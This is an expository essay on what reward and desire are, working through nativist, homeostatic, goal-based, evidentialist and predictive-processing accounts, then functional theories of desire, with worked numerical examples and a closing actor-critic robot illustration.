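Cigarettes tempt a smoker more on some evenings than on others, but her wish to quit may last for years. If all her wanting serves to maximise or minimise a single quantity, that quantity has to account for both desires. The obvious candidate is reward, which has two jobs in reinforcement learning. It corrects the learner's estimates, and its total is what the learner's choices should maximise. An engineer can pick a number that does both jobs for a machine. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asks whether anything does both in people, and calls this the puzzle of reward. To correct estimates from birth, a signal has to be simple, like the response to a sweet taste. But what someone ultimately pursues has to matter to her in its own right, and people seem to pursue things as complicated as truth or their children's happiness.

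### Innate rewards and what evolution would favour

One answer is nativism, the view that people are born with a reward signal that a few kinds of stimulus trigger, chiefly high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. Everything else, such as a £20 note, gains its value by predicting these stimuli. Nativism suits temporal-difference learning, which needs a stable input, and de Font-Reaulx finds the view implicit in much of neuroscience.

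The problem with nativism is that it turns every other pursuit into a means. A mathematician would care about a proof, and a father about his child, only for the sake of food, sex or safety. Nativism also seems to imply that people should wirehead, which means producing the reward signal without what it normally indicates. The term comes from experiments in which rats worked to send a current through wires into their own brains. If people ultimately pursue the signal, the best life would consist of pressing a button that triggers it. Some people come close to this when they scroll compulsively through bad news, but de Font-Reaulx points out that we treat this as pathological and can resist it on reflection.

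A nativist could reply that people who have never pressed such a button haven't learned to value it. That may explain why few people look for one, but not why someone who knows exactly how good the button feels may still think a life spent pressing it would be wasted.

The complaint about mathematicians and fathers assumes that innate rewards are few and crude, but evolution may have supplied others. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward function for a learner as the one that leads to the highest average fitness across the environments it might face. When they searched for the best function in simulated worlds, they found that it rewarded something other than fitness itself.

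In one experiment, the learner lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing. But a thirsty learner couldn't eat, and after a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave these rewards:

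| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The learner was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. The rewards in that row penalise thirst by 0.04, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness also penalised thirst. With heavier penalties, the learner spent less time thirsty but didn't eat often enough.

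A learner rewarded only for eating has to work out from occasional meals that water makes eating possible. If it is also penalised for thirst, it doesn't have to work this out. Water is useful in all of these worlds, so evolution can build its usefulness into the reward function, but each learner still has to find out where the water is. The penalty helps only because the learner's lifetime is limited, since with unlimited experience it would discover the use of water anyway.

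In another experiment, the food was in closed boxes and escaped unless the learner ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function reduced the penalty for hunger from 0.05 to 0.01 while a box was half open. The learner therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and it was ready when the food appeared. An observer would have called it curious. Singh and colleagues think that evolution probably made exploration and play rewarding in themselves. If so, a nativist needn't say that the mathematician really wants food.

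These experiments also separate what evolution selects for from what people want. Nora may feel thirst because her ancestors left more children if they drank, but she doesn't want tea in order to have children. And rewards that suited her ancestors may suit her badly. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) simulated agents whose rewards evolved as they reproduced and died. The results depended on the food supply, and too much food stopped rewards from evolving.

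### Reward as a return to balance

Homeostatic theories derive reward from the body's needs, as when Nora's first cup of tea reduced her shortage of fluid and her second took her past the optimum. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) give each need a set point, the level that is best for the body, and define drive as the overall distance from all the set points.

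Suppose Nora is three units short of food and four short of fluid. If her drive is the straight-line distance from having enough of both, it is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A pot of tea that supplies all the fluid reduces it to 3, a reward of 2. If she weren't hungry, the same tea would reduce her drive from 4 to 0, a reward of 4, so her hunger halves the reward of drinking. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete in this way, for example that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

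A sandwich would supply the missing food. Nora can have it before or after the tea:

| Order | Drive | Rewards | Total | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, then sandwich | 5 → 3 → 0 | 2, then 3 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Sandwich, then tea | 5 → 4 → 0 | 1, then 4 | 5 | 4.6 |

Without discounting, the total depends only on where she starts and ends, so even a route that nearly killed her would be as good as any other. With discounting, it is better to reduce the larger need first. The reason is clear if D₀ is her drive at the start, D₁ her drive after one step, and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is then

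D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

She can't change D₀, so she gets the most reward by keeping the discounted sum of later drives as low as possible. Keramati and Gutkin prove that this holds generally. Maximising reward and minimising deviation therefore describe the same behaviour.

Drive-reduction theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, lost support partly because animals work for things that meet no need. Hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no calories. Meeting a need also isn't always rewarding. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in some animals and directly to the stomach in others. Only the animals that got water in their mouths switched to the yellow key.

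Keramati and Gutkin argue that an animal can't wait for digestion to find out what a meal has done for it. It estimates from taste and smell how much the food will reduce its drive, and that estimate is the reward. Saccharin is therefore rewarding because it tastes as if it will meet a need, while water piped into the stomach isn't, because the animal can't taste it. To explain overeating, they add a bonus, T, to the reward for very palatable food. If Nora has eaten enough and another bite would raise her drive by 1, the reward for that bite is −1. A T of 2 raises it to +1, so she keeps eating.

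The bonus T seems to be included because some rewards have nothing to do with need. The estimate from taste is more instructive because it means a reward signal can be wrong. An animal that drinks saccharin gets the signal without the nutrition it normally indicates, which is a mild case of wireheading.

### Goals as set points

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) suggest that people acquire set points during their lives for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and that reward is progress towards these set points.

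People might be minimising their distance from a goal. A student decides to become a lawyer, and then studies because passing her exams brings her closer, without comparing every possible future by its total reward. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of taxi drivers who tended to work until they had earned a fixed amount and then go home, even on days when customers were plentiful. Someone maximising income would have worked longest on those days.

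In one experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of. Two lions and six elephants earned two units, so adding a lion would increase the earnings but adding more elephants would not. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, tracked how much each choice evened out the numbers, regardless of the total number of animals. This is some evidence that the brain can compute distance from a balance. But people earned money by balancing the numbers, so the experiment doesn't establish that they pursue balance for its own sake.

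This second answer allows for the variety of things people want, but it doesn't explain where goals come from. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that reward can't explain goals if reward is itself progress towards a goal. They suggest that people may adopt more complex goals as means of meeting simple needs, and get others from friends and advertisers, but they admit they don't know how people arrive at their goals. De Font-Reaulx adds that acquiring a goal is naturally understood as a kind of learning, and learning already requires something to aim at. It is also doubtful that a wish to prove a conjecture about prime numbers works in the brain the way a need for calories does.

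Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a rule by which an agent might choose its own goals. The agent favours goals that should turn out better than it currently expects:

U = V − V̂,

where V is the value the agent would actually obtain by pursuing the goal and V̂ is its present estimate. Suppose Nora could learn to juggle, with a V of 0.8, but her estimate is only 0.3. Then U is 0.5. Making tea has a V of 0.9, but she knows this already, so its U is 0. She takes up juggling, and once she can do it well, its U falls to 0 too and she moves on. Gershman connects this with evidence that people quickly get used to good fortune.

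The rule also deals with a kind of wireheading that goals make possible. Someone who sets her own goals could declare every situation a success, but she would soon expect success everywhere, and U would be 0. Gershman allows a mixture of U and V for cases like a parent's concern for a child, which doesn't fade when the child is reliably well. The rule stops the regress because it is part of how the agent works and isn't chosen by the agent, so the goal-based answer seems to need something innate. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) treats evolved signals and acquired set points as complementary, and takes no position on how the mind assigns rewards.

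### Reward as evidence

The view that de Font-Reaulx defends, evidentialism, assigns the two jobs to different things. Reward signals are innate and simple, and they correct our estimates, but we don't pursue them. They are evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which the mind represents and tries to obtain. (In the theory, basic value takes the place of reward, not of the value function.)

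When Nora looks at a tree, light produces a signal in her retina, and her brain uses it to represent how far away the tree is. The representation is about the distance, even though the retinal signal is the only information her brain has. In the same way, the taste of cheese produces a reward signal, which updates a representation of how good the cheese is.

The formal model changes an ordinary decision problem in one respect. A hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u of every step, and the agent's aim is to maximise the discounted sum of u. It never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation o, such as a reward signal, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

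new P(θ) ∝ P(o | θ) × old P(θ).

If the signal always equals u and the agent can rely on that, this reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* develops a related model in which the agent can estimate its reward only through experiments, some of which sacrifice reward.

Suppose Nora is considering a doughnut and thinks its basic value is equally likely to be 6 or −3, so her estimate is 1.5. She tastes it, and it is sweet, which is twice as likely if the value is 6. The probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3, and her estimate rises to 3. Then she reads "600 calories" on the box, which is four times as likely if the value is −3. The probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3, and her estimate falls to 0. She now wants the doughnut less, though it tastes as good as before. De Font-Reaulx also uses a doughnut to argue that reasoning can revise a value directly.

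On the evidentialist view, wireheading resembles an optical illusion. If Nora knows that pressing a button will send a current through her brain and produce the reward signal whatever the world is like, the signal is equally probable under every θ, and Bayes' rule leaves her beliefs unchanged. Pressing the button would only create misleading evidence about what she is after. This explains better than nativism does why people think a life spent pressing the button would be wasted. But a person can feel the pull of her phone while knowing that it has nothing to offer her, just as a straight stick still looks bent in water to someone who knows it is straight. Explaining that pull still requires something like incentive salience, because evidentialism accounts only for her judgment.

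An agent can benefit from the evidence without reasoning by Bayes' rule. De Font-Reaulx notes that, under standard assumptions, temporal-difference learning finds the right values if the signal equals basic value on average. Suppose a salad has a basic value of 5 and its signal is 3 or 7 with equal chance. The errors cancel out, and the estimate settles around 5. Now suppose the agent's target is healthy eating but its signal responds to sugar, averaging 2 for the salad and 6 for a cake whose basic value is 1. The estimates then settle around 2 and 6, so the agent chooses cake, and further experience won't correct the error.

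But what makes it true that this agent is after healthy eating and gets misled, rather than just being after sugar? Perception can be checked against an independent fact, such as the distance to a tree, which a surveyor can measure. De Font-Reaulx replies that basic value needn't correspond to anything in the world, because it is a quantity defined by its role in the mind, where it regulates motivation in proportion to its size. For example, we can fully explain the behaviour of Kurt, a man who optimises for holiness, even if nothing is holy.

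Kurt is a favourable example for evidentialism because he has a concept of holiness and presumably some opinions about what is holy, so we can tell when a signal misleads him by his own standards. A mouse may have no such concept or opinions. Its motivation depends on its estimates, which depend on the signal. Unless some further state of the mouse represents a target, it is hard to see what could make "health" a better description of its aim than "sugar". Evidentialism is therefore most convincing for creatures that can question their own rewards.

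It also has a surprising consequence for intrinsic desire. De Font-Reaulx concludes that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", because every motivational state tracks expected basic value. A father might object that he wants his child to be well, and that the child's health isn't a sign of something else he wants. The evidentialist can answer that representing the child's health as having basic value just is wanting it. If so, basic value is more like a form that all desires share than a further thing people pursue.

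### Values in the way options are divided

All three answers locate desire in a quantity attached to outcomes. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that some of what people value lies in how they divide up the outcomes in the first place. For example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?"

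The question can change what she eats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four dishes would give her these rewards:

| | Spicy | Mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Dairy | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 7 | 4 | |

If Masha first chooses between meat and dairy by their averages, she picks dairy and then the mild dairy dish, worth 7. If she first chooses between spicy and mild, she picks spicy and then the spicy meat dish, worth 9. Each dish has the same reward in both cases. Someone who compared all four dishes at once would choose the spicy meat however she grouped them, and Aronowitz accepts that the argument doesn't apply to ideal agents. But people planning a whole day can't compare everything, so they have to group their options.

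Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values aspects of her former religious life. The example shows that a reward function alone doesn't determine what somebody pursues, and it gives us reason to doubt that the choice of three states for Nora's kitchen was neutral. It is less clear that Masha's categories amount to a desire. A retired postman may still divide the town into delivery rounds without wanting to deliver anything. If Masha feels no reluctance when someone offers her a cheeseburger, she may still be asking her old question out of habit, after the desire behind it has gone.

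### Desires as predictions

Some theorists think the brain doesn't need to maximise anything, because everything it does reduces a single loss. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and minimises the error in those predictions. A neural network in training can reduce its error only by changing its parameters, but a brain can also act on the world to make its predictions come true. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) illustrates the idea with a hungry rat. We would normally say that the rat presses a lever because it wants food and believes the lever delivers it. On the predictive account, the rat expects not to be hungry in the future, so it expects to press the lever, and this expectation leads it to press.

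The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle states the idea in terms of surprise. The surprise of a state is −ln p, where p is the probability of finding the organism in that state. Free energy is never lower than surprise, and an organism could calculate it from the information it has, which it couldn't do for surprise. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with bodily needs by making the probability of a state proportional to e^(−D), where D is drive. The tea that reduced Nora's drive from 5 to 3 then takes her to a state about 7.4 times as probable, so her surprise falls by 2, the same as the reward calculated earlier.

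The match is easy to produce, because the same step turns almost any drive function into a probability. Saying that behaviour minimises surprise under some distribution is no more informative than saying that it maximises some function, which is true of all behaviour. The claim is informative only if the brain actually contains the distribution and uses it as a prediction. But if Nora is lost in a desert, the formula still makes it probable that she has enough fluid, while any sensible forecast makes it improbable. A probability that ignores the evidence looks more like a record of what her body needs than a prediction.

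Predictive theorists explain how such a prediction can lead to action by appealing to precision, the weight the brain gives to a source of information. In a simple version,

estimate = w × prediction + (1 − w) × evidence,

where w is the weight on the prediction. Suppose Nora's hand is at her side, 30 centimetres from a mug, and her brain predicts that it is at the mug. If w is low, she learns that her hand hasn't moved and drops the prediction. To move the hand, the brain has to make w high and let her reflexes remove the error. But with w at 0.9, she will represent her hand as 27 centimetres along the way before it has moved at all. If somebody knocks it back 5 centimetres, her estimate will change by only half a centimetre.

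Yon and colleagues object that people monitor their movements while making them, and adjust quickly when something disturbs their reach. One state can't represent both that the hand is at Nora's side and that she wants it at the mug. They allow that the brain may use a single kind of state at some levels, but not at every level. They also point to the gap between wanting and liking in addiction, which is easier to explain if expecting and wanting are different states.

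### The dark room

If people only minimised prediction error, it seems they should stay in a dark, silent room, where they could predict darkness and always be right. Nobody lives like this, and the usual explanation is that people want things the room doesn't contain.

Defenders of predictive processing reply that people have stubbornly optimistic expectations. Nora's brain predicts that she will have enough to eat and drink and will come across new things. In a dark room these predictions soon fail, and she can make them come true only by leaving. This answers the objection about her behaviour. But a state that persists whatever the evidence and moves her to change the world to match it has the direction of fit of a desire, so the explanation still includes a desire, even if the state is called a prediction.

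*What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) argues that the proposed solutions to the dark room problem are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. The free energy principle may escape this objection, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real organisms. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes a dilemma from Klein's later work. Suppose that what moves Nora is the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If evidence can revise it, a long spell without water should lead her to expect thirst and stop looking for a drink. If evidence can't revise it, she will go on drinking after she hears that the water is contaminated. The theorist can add "unless the water is contaminated", but the possible exceptions are endless, and Nora could hardly have been born with them all. If desires are separate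 from beliefs, she stops wanting that water, and her other beliefs can stay as they are.

Clark (2020) argues in *Beyond desire?* that predictive processing can accommodate desires, which emerge as webs of prior beliefs. As Junker and colleagues explain the proposal, these include counterfactual predictions about what we would observe if we acted in a certain way, and the precision of those predictions determines how strongly they move us. This avoids the absurd result that Nora, who wants tea, believes she is already drinking it. But she can predict just as confidently what would happen if she drank arsenic, and that prediction doesn't move her to drink it. Precision can't explain the difference if it measures reliability, and if it instead measures how much an outcome matters to her, it plays the role of a desire. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* proposes that feeling helps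 set precision, which may well be right, but this adds something besides prediction to the account.

More recent models don't force one state to be both belief and desire, so an agent can believe it is in one state while desiring to be in another. According to Junker and colleagues, an agent in these models scores each policy by how well it would reduce uncertainty and bring about preferred outcomes. The modeller writes the preferences as probabilities. Suppose Nora's model assigns 0.9 to having tea and 0.1 to having none. When she finds the tin empty, her forecast of having tea drops almost to zero, and she may start planning a trip to the shop. The 0.9 doesn't change, because it represents her preference rather than a forecast.

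The two versions of predictive processing therefore treat desire differently. The version with optimistic expectations would eliminate desire as a separate kind of state, and it has trouble with reaching hands and contaminated water. The version with preferences avoids that trouble by keeping desires, although its mathematical description has no term for them. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, likewise argue that such models do not conflict with ordinary talk of belief and desire. Such a model may explain how Nora's preference for tea combines with her uncertainty about the tin to send her to the shop, but it takes the preference for granted.

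## Accounts that define desire by what it does

In predictive models that keep preferences, a modeller assigns 0.9 to Nora's having tea, but the mathematics doesn't explain why that number should count as a desire. On a functional account, a state is a desire because of what it does. Philosophers who accept this disagree about whether a state is a desire because it produces action, presents something as good, drives learning, or does enough of these at once.

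### Being disposed to act

Since Hume, most philosophers have assumed that desire is essentially a state that motivates. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call this the main dogma about desire. In its simplest form, the view is that wanting something is being disposed to bring it about. This implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith avoid this result by including belief. On Stalnaker's definition, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to get her tea if her beliefs were true. If she opens the blue tin because she wrongly thinks the tea is in it, she still wants tea. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, adds that perceptions and memories can take the place of beliefs, so dogs can have desires too.

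A disposition can exist without showing itself. Sugar, for example, is soluble even when it is dry. So Nora can want tea while she is asleep, or while a stronger desire keeps her at her desk. She can also want a cooler kitchen when she can do nothing about the heat, because she would open a window if she came to believe it would help.

Dennis Stampe's counterexample is a tennis player who believes that swinging a certain way will make him double fault, and who is so unnerved by the thought that he becomes inclined to swing that way. He is then disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, though he doesn't want one. A defender could reply that Smith's definition requires a disposition to take *whatever* actions the player believes would work. Knocking both balls gently into the net would also produce a double fault, and the nervous player has no inclination to do that. But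 if every new way of failing that occurred to him attracted him in the same manner, he would meet the definition and still want to win the point.

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau appeal to biological function instead. A thing's function is what it is for, which can differ from what it tends to do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. On their account, a desire is a state whose function is to bring about its own satisfaction, whether or not it succeeds. The function of the tennis player's belief is to track how serves turn out, so its effect on his arm doesn't make it a desire.

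The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a remaining difficulty. Some philosophers hold that judging something to be good can move a person to act without any desire for it. Nora, for example, may go to a residents' meeting only because she thinks she ought to. If moving people to act is part of the function of such judgments, that function doesn't distinguish desires from judgments. Defenders can deny that a judgment ever moves anyone by itself, or they can add a further mark of desire, such as a disposition to feel pleasure.

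Other desires seem to have no connection with action at all. Someone may want never to have been born, want pi to be a rational number, or want a committee to decide in her favour whatever she does. Asking what she would do if she knew how, as with Nora and the heat, doesn't help in the committee case. If the applicant came to believe that a bribe would secure the decision, it would no longer be a decision that the committee makes whatever she does. One reply is that these states are wishes, not desires. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, doubts that the difference is deep. Someone who wishes for a thing and then discovers that she can get it seems to change her view of what she can do, not her attitude to the thing.

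Federico Lauria describes a Romeo so depressed that he has lost every disposition to act, though he still strongly wants Juliet to do well. Pineda-Oliva doubts that this is conceivable. An illness could presumably damage whatever connects a desire to action and leave the desire intact, but only if the desire is distinct from that connection, which is what the two disagree about.

### The man who turns on radios

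Warren Quinn asks the opposite question, whether a disposition to act is enough. He imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn doubts that this state would make sense of his behaviour, let alone give him a reason for it. Desires normally make sense of what people do, so he concludes that a disposition alone is not a desire. Later writers call the man in the example Radioman.

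Pineda-Oliva thinks Radioman seems puzzling only because he has no further purpose. But people do many things just because they want to, such as following a bird's flight. Pineda-Oliva then changes the example so that the man is disposed to be in noisy places. When he enters a quiet room, he turns on a radio, opens the windows to let in the traffic noise, or sings. We would readily say that this man wants noise. Pineda-Oliva compares a Radioman who says he detests turning on radios to an addict who says she detests a drug while taking it. The addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it.

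The comparison with the bird doesn't settle much because, as Pineda-Oliva admits, someone who watches a bird may well see some good in watching it. The example of noise is more persuasive, but it adds something that Quinn left out. The man now chooses among several means according to what he believes will work. Quinn's Radioman may have only a habit, which a particular stimulus triggers and which always leads to the same movement. Pineda-Oliva uses this difference to explain why habits aren't desires, although they too dispose people to act. (Intentions differ from desires in another way. Nobody can intend both to stay in and to go out, but people often want both.)

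If Radioman's state is as rigid as a habit, he doesn't meet the refined definition, so he isn't a counterexample to it. If he goes out for batteries whenever a radio is dead, it is much harder to deny that he wants it on. Someone on Quinn's side can still answer that an activity can be pointless even if someone pursues it resourcefully.

### Seeming good

What Radioman lacks, on a good-based theory, is any sense that turning on radios is good. The simplest theory of this kind, perhaps Socrates' own, is that wanting something is believing it to be good. David Lewis argued in 1988 that this conflicts with decision theory. Let A be that Nora gets tea, and G that her getting tea is good. In the simplest version of the thesis, she wants tea exactly as strongly as she believes G, so the strength of her desire equals P(G). Decision theorists work out how desirable A is on the supposition that A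 is true, so finding out that A is true doesn't change its desirability. The thesis therefore requires

P(G | A) = P(G),

and this has to remain true whatever else she learns. Suppose A and G each have a probability of 1/2 and are independent, so the four combinations of true and false each have a probability of 1/4. Nora then learns only that A and G aren't both false. The three remaining combinations now have a probability of 1/3 each. P(G) has risen to 2/3, but P(G | A) is still 1/2, so the equation fails. Some philosophers have answered Lewis by formulating the thesis differently, and others doubt that decision theory represents the right things.

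Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid the argument by treating desire as an appearance instead of a belief. In their view, to want something is for it to appear good, much as a face can look familiar before one has decided whose it is. In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's book, Oddie says that this explains how desires can make sense of actions as well as cause them, since if tea appears good to someone, that person has some reason to get it. The theory doesn't require anything to be good, because people would still have desires even if every appearance of goodness were an illusion.

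Appearances can also persist despite a contrary belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, describes a similar case of desire. Tom loves chocolate and wants a slice of rather dry cake for its chocolate coating. A scientist then alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and no pleasure, and Tom believes this when told. He now thinks that the coating counts against eating the cake, but he still feels inclined to eat it. If his desire had been a belief that he had reason to eat the cake, it should have disappeared when the evidence changed.

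Shaw also objects to the idea that something has to appear to a person *as a reason*. A small child who wants ice cream may not have the concept of a reason, but her desire makes sense of her choice just as an adult's would. Rats raise a similar problem, since they seem to want to get away from cats but probably don't represent anything as good. Shaw proposes instead that basic desires, such as those for food, have the biological function of attuning us to our reasons. The child can then have such a desire without being able to think about reasons.

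Pineda-Oliva's main objection is that Oddie's theory allows desires to continue after people get what they want. Once an employee has spoken to her boss about a pay rise, she stops wanting to have that conversation. If her desire was a disposition to bring the conversation about, it naturally ends when she believes the conversation has taken place. But the conversation may still seem good to her, and on Oddie's theory she should then still want it. Oddie replies that a desire in a thin sense can outlast its satisfaction, while the desires that lead to action also involve some uncertainty about whether what is wanted is or will be the case. Pineda-Oliva complains that Oddie is merely writing the missing feature into the definition.

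The complaint is fair, but the principle behind it also has awkward cases. For example, a happily married man may say he still wants to be married to his wife. Pineda-Oliva could treat this like the desire for a long and healthy life, which a healthy person has not finished satisfying.

Oddie's theory also needs an account of what it is for something to appear good. If the appearance is a conscious experience, the theory defines desire by how it feels. If it is an evaluative representation, meaning a state that encodes how favourable something is and influences choice, the theory defines desire by its role. Pineda-Oliva argues that this role will turn out to be the motivational one, which would make Oddie's theory the same as the motivational theory. This doesn't seem to follow, because the depressed Romeo might have a state that registers how well Juliet is doing and directs his attention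 to news of her, even though it no longer moves him to act.

### Driving learning

Fred Dretske proposed that desires determine which outcomes an animal learns from, and Timothy Schroeder developed this into a complete theory. According to Schroeder, to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. "Reward" here means whatever triggers this kind of learning, whether or not anyone has earned it.

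*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) retells an example from Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly's *In Praise of Desire*. Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back as his partner approaches, and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to step that way again. According to the theory, Juan wants his partner to smile, or wants something that the smile signifies, such as approval. He can want this even when he isn't dancing, because his desire is a standing arrangement in his brain that produces the learning signal when he sees signs of approval.

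Schroeder argues for the theory by claiming that the signs of desire have a common cause. When Nora wants tea, she tends to act, to feel pleasure or displeasure, and to think about tea. Schroeder interprets the neuroscience as tracing all three to the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system, whose output is a learning signal. Tan adds that people with extreme forms of Parkinson's disease, which kills cells in this system, can lose all voluntary movement and can't regain it by drawing on their beliefs about what is best. If one system produces all the signs of desire and its output is a signal for learning from reward, then desire is the part of that system that determines what counts as a reward.

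On this account, a creature could want sunny days without doing anything to bring them about, enjoying them, or minding the clouds. It would only need to represent sunny days and learn from them in the right way, even if it could not move or feel at all. Such a creature is unlike the examples from which people learn the word "desire", and many philosophers find it hard to accept that it could want anything.

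Schroeder argues in defence that desire is a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature and whose essence scientists may have to discover. People first picked out water as the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes. Chemists later found that it is H₂O, so steam is water too, although nobody can drink it. Hilary Putnam imagined a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, and argued that it wouldn't be water. In the same way, the familiar signs of desire may help us find it without being present in every case.

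Arpaly and Schroeder's theory has an advantage here over theories that equate desire with a disposition to act. A father's wish for his daughter's welfare may move him less when he is sleepy or in low spirits, but he doesn't want her to be well any less. If his desire causes his actions and feelings, its strength can stay the same while its effects vary. Arpaly and Schroeder also deny that Radioman wants to turn on radios, because being disposed to do something isn't the same as learning from it. Pober allows that they might have a problem with a modified Radioman whose reward system responds when a radio comes on but who is otherwise as Quinn described him.

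The common-cause argument has weak points. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Schroeder's 2004 book, *Three Faces of Desire*, objects that he moves between two meanings of "reward". In psychology, a reward is whatever reinforces behaviour. In ordinary speech, it is something a person wants and gets in return for something she has done. Only the ordinary meaning has an obvious link to desire, so a theory of reinforcement may not explain what desire is. The reviewer also doubts his account of hunger, in which a child reaching for a roll wants it only as a means of keeping the body's internal levels steady.

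The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* grants that every desire may need the dopamine system to lead to action. It doesn't follow that every desire is located there. Some desires may come from learning by reward and others from judgments about what would be best, which might help to explain how people control their cravings. Desire could then turn out to be more than one kind of thing, as jade turned out to be two different minerals. Some natural-kind theorists would conclude that scientists should stop using the word "desire".

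Pober accepts the natural-kind method but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder picked the wrong state of the reward system. The system computes both the reward a person is receiving and the reward she expects. Marge, for example, has never eaten frogs' legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries some to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Because the taste produces a positive learning signal, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that she had wanted frogs' legs all along, or at least something they provide. Pober finds it more natural to say that she acquired the desire at dinner.

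Pober also argues from timing. Desires make people go and get things, so they have to be active before the things arrive, when only the expectation of reward can be active. Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expectations but rejected the idea, on the ground that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober answers that their own theory makes representations part of a desire, so they can't reject expectations just because they represent something.

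### Doing enough of the usual things

Lewis's own theory of mental states lets all the signs of desire count. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he compares everyday psychology to a detective's reconstruction of a crime. The detective says that X, Y and Z did various things, and anyone who wants to know who X is has to find the person who did what X did. Everyday psychology includes many such claims about desire. It combines with belief to produce action, its satisfaction tends to bring pleasure, its object tends to seem good, and news about the object catches one's attention. A desire is whatever inner state does enough of this. (Some philosophers apply a similar list to the whole agent instead of looking for an inner state.)

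Lewis's theory deals easily with the odd cases because it doesn't have to find one feature that every desire has. The depressed Romeo no longer acts on his desire, but it may still do most of the other things on the list. The tennis player's nerves push him towards a double fault, but he isn't pleased when he serves one, and nothing about it seems good to him. Radioman's urge and the immobile creature's response to sunshine do very little of what desires usually do.

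The word "enough" is vague, but so is the ordinary concept of desire, and there may be no precise answer to whether some animals have desires. The theory has more trouble if several different states each do part of what it says desire does, and none does most of it.

### The parts of an actor-critic program

Some reinforcement-learning programs really do divide the work in this way. An actor-critic program has an actor, which stores a tendency towards each action, and a critic, which estimates the value of each situation. Suppose one of these programs runs a robot in Nora's kitchen, with the same rewards as before: −1 for boiling the kettle, 10 for making the tea, and 0 for sitting. After each step, the program calculates the same prediction error as in the model of the rat, r + γV(next) − V(present), with γ = 0.9. It adds half the error to the critic's estimate for the situation it was in,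 and half to the actor's tendency towards the action it took. If h is the tendency to boil a cold kettle and the tendency to sit stays at 0, the robot boils the kettle with probability eʰ/(eʰ + 1). Suppose it makes tea twice without ever sitting:

| | At the start | After one pot | After two pots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for making tea | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Critic: value of a cold kettle | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
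| Critic: value of a hot kettle | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Actor: tendency to boil | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of boiling a cold kettle | 50% | 38% | 82% |

The first time the robot boils the kettle, the error is −1, because the critic's estimates do not yet reflect the tea that will follow. The robot therefore becomes less likely to boil the kettle again. Making the tea then produces an error of 10, which raises the value of a hot kettle to 5. The next time the robot boils the kettle, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 5 − (−0.5) = 4, and the robot becomes more likely to boil it again.

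The actor has nothing that works like a belief about how to get tea, though it seems the natural place to look for a disposition to act. If an engineer swapped the buttons for brewing and sitting, the robot would keep pressing the old button until further errors changed its tendencies. Telling it about the swap would not help, because the program has nowhere to store that information. By Stalnaker's and Smith's definition, the robot has no desire for tea, only something like a habit. A program that also had a model of the kitchen, and used it to work out which button to press, would come much closer to desiring tea.

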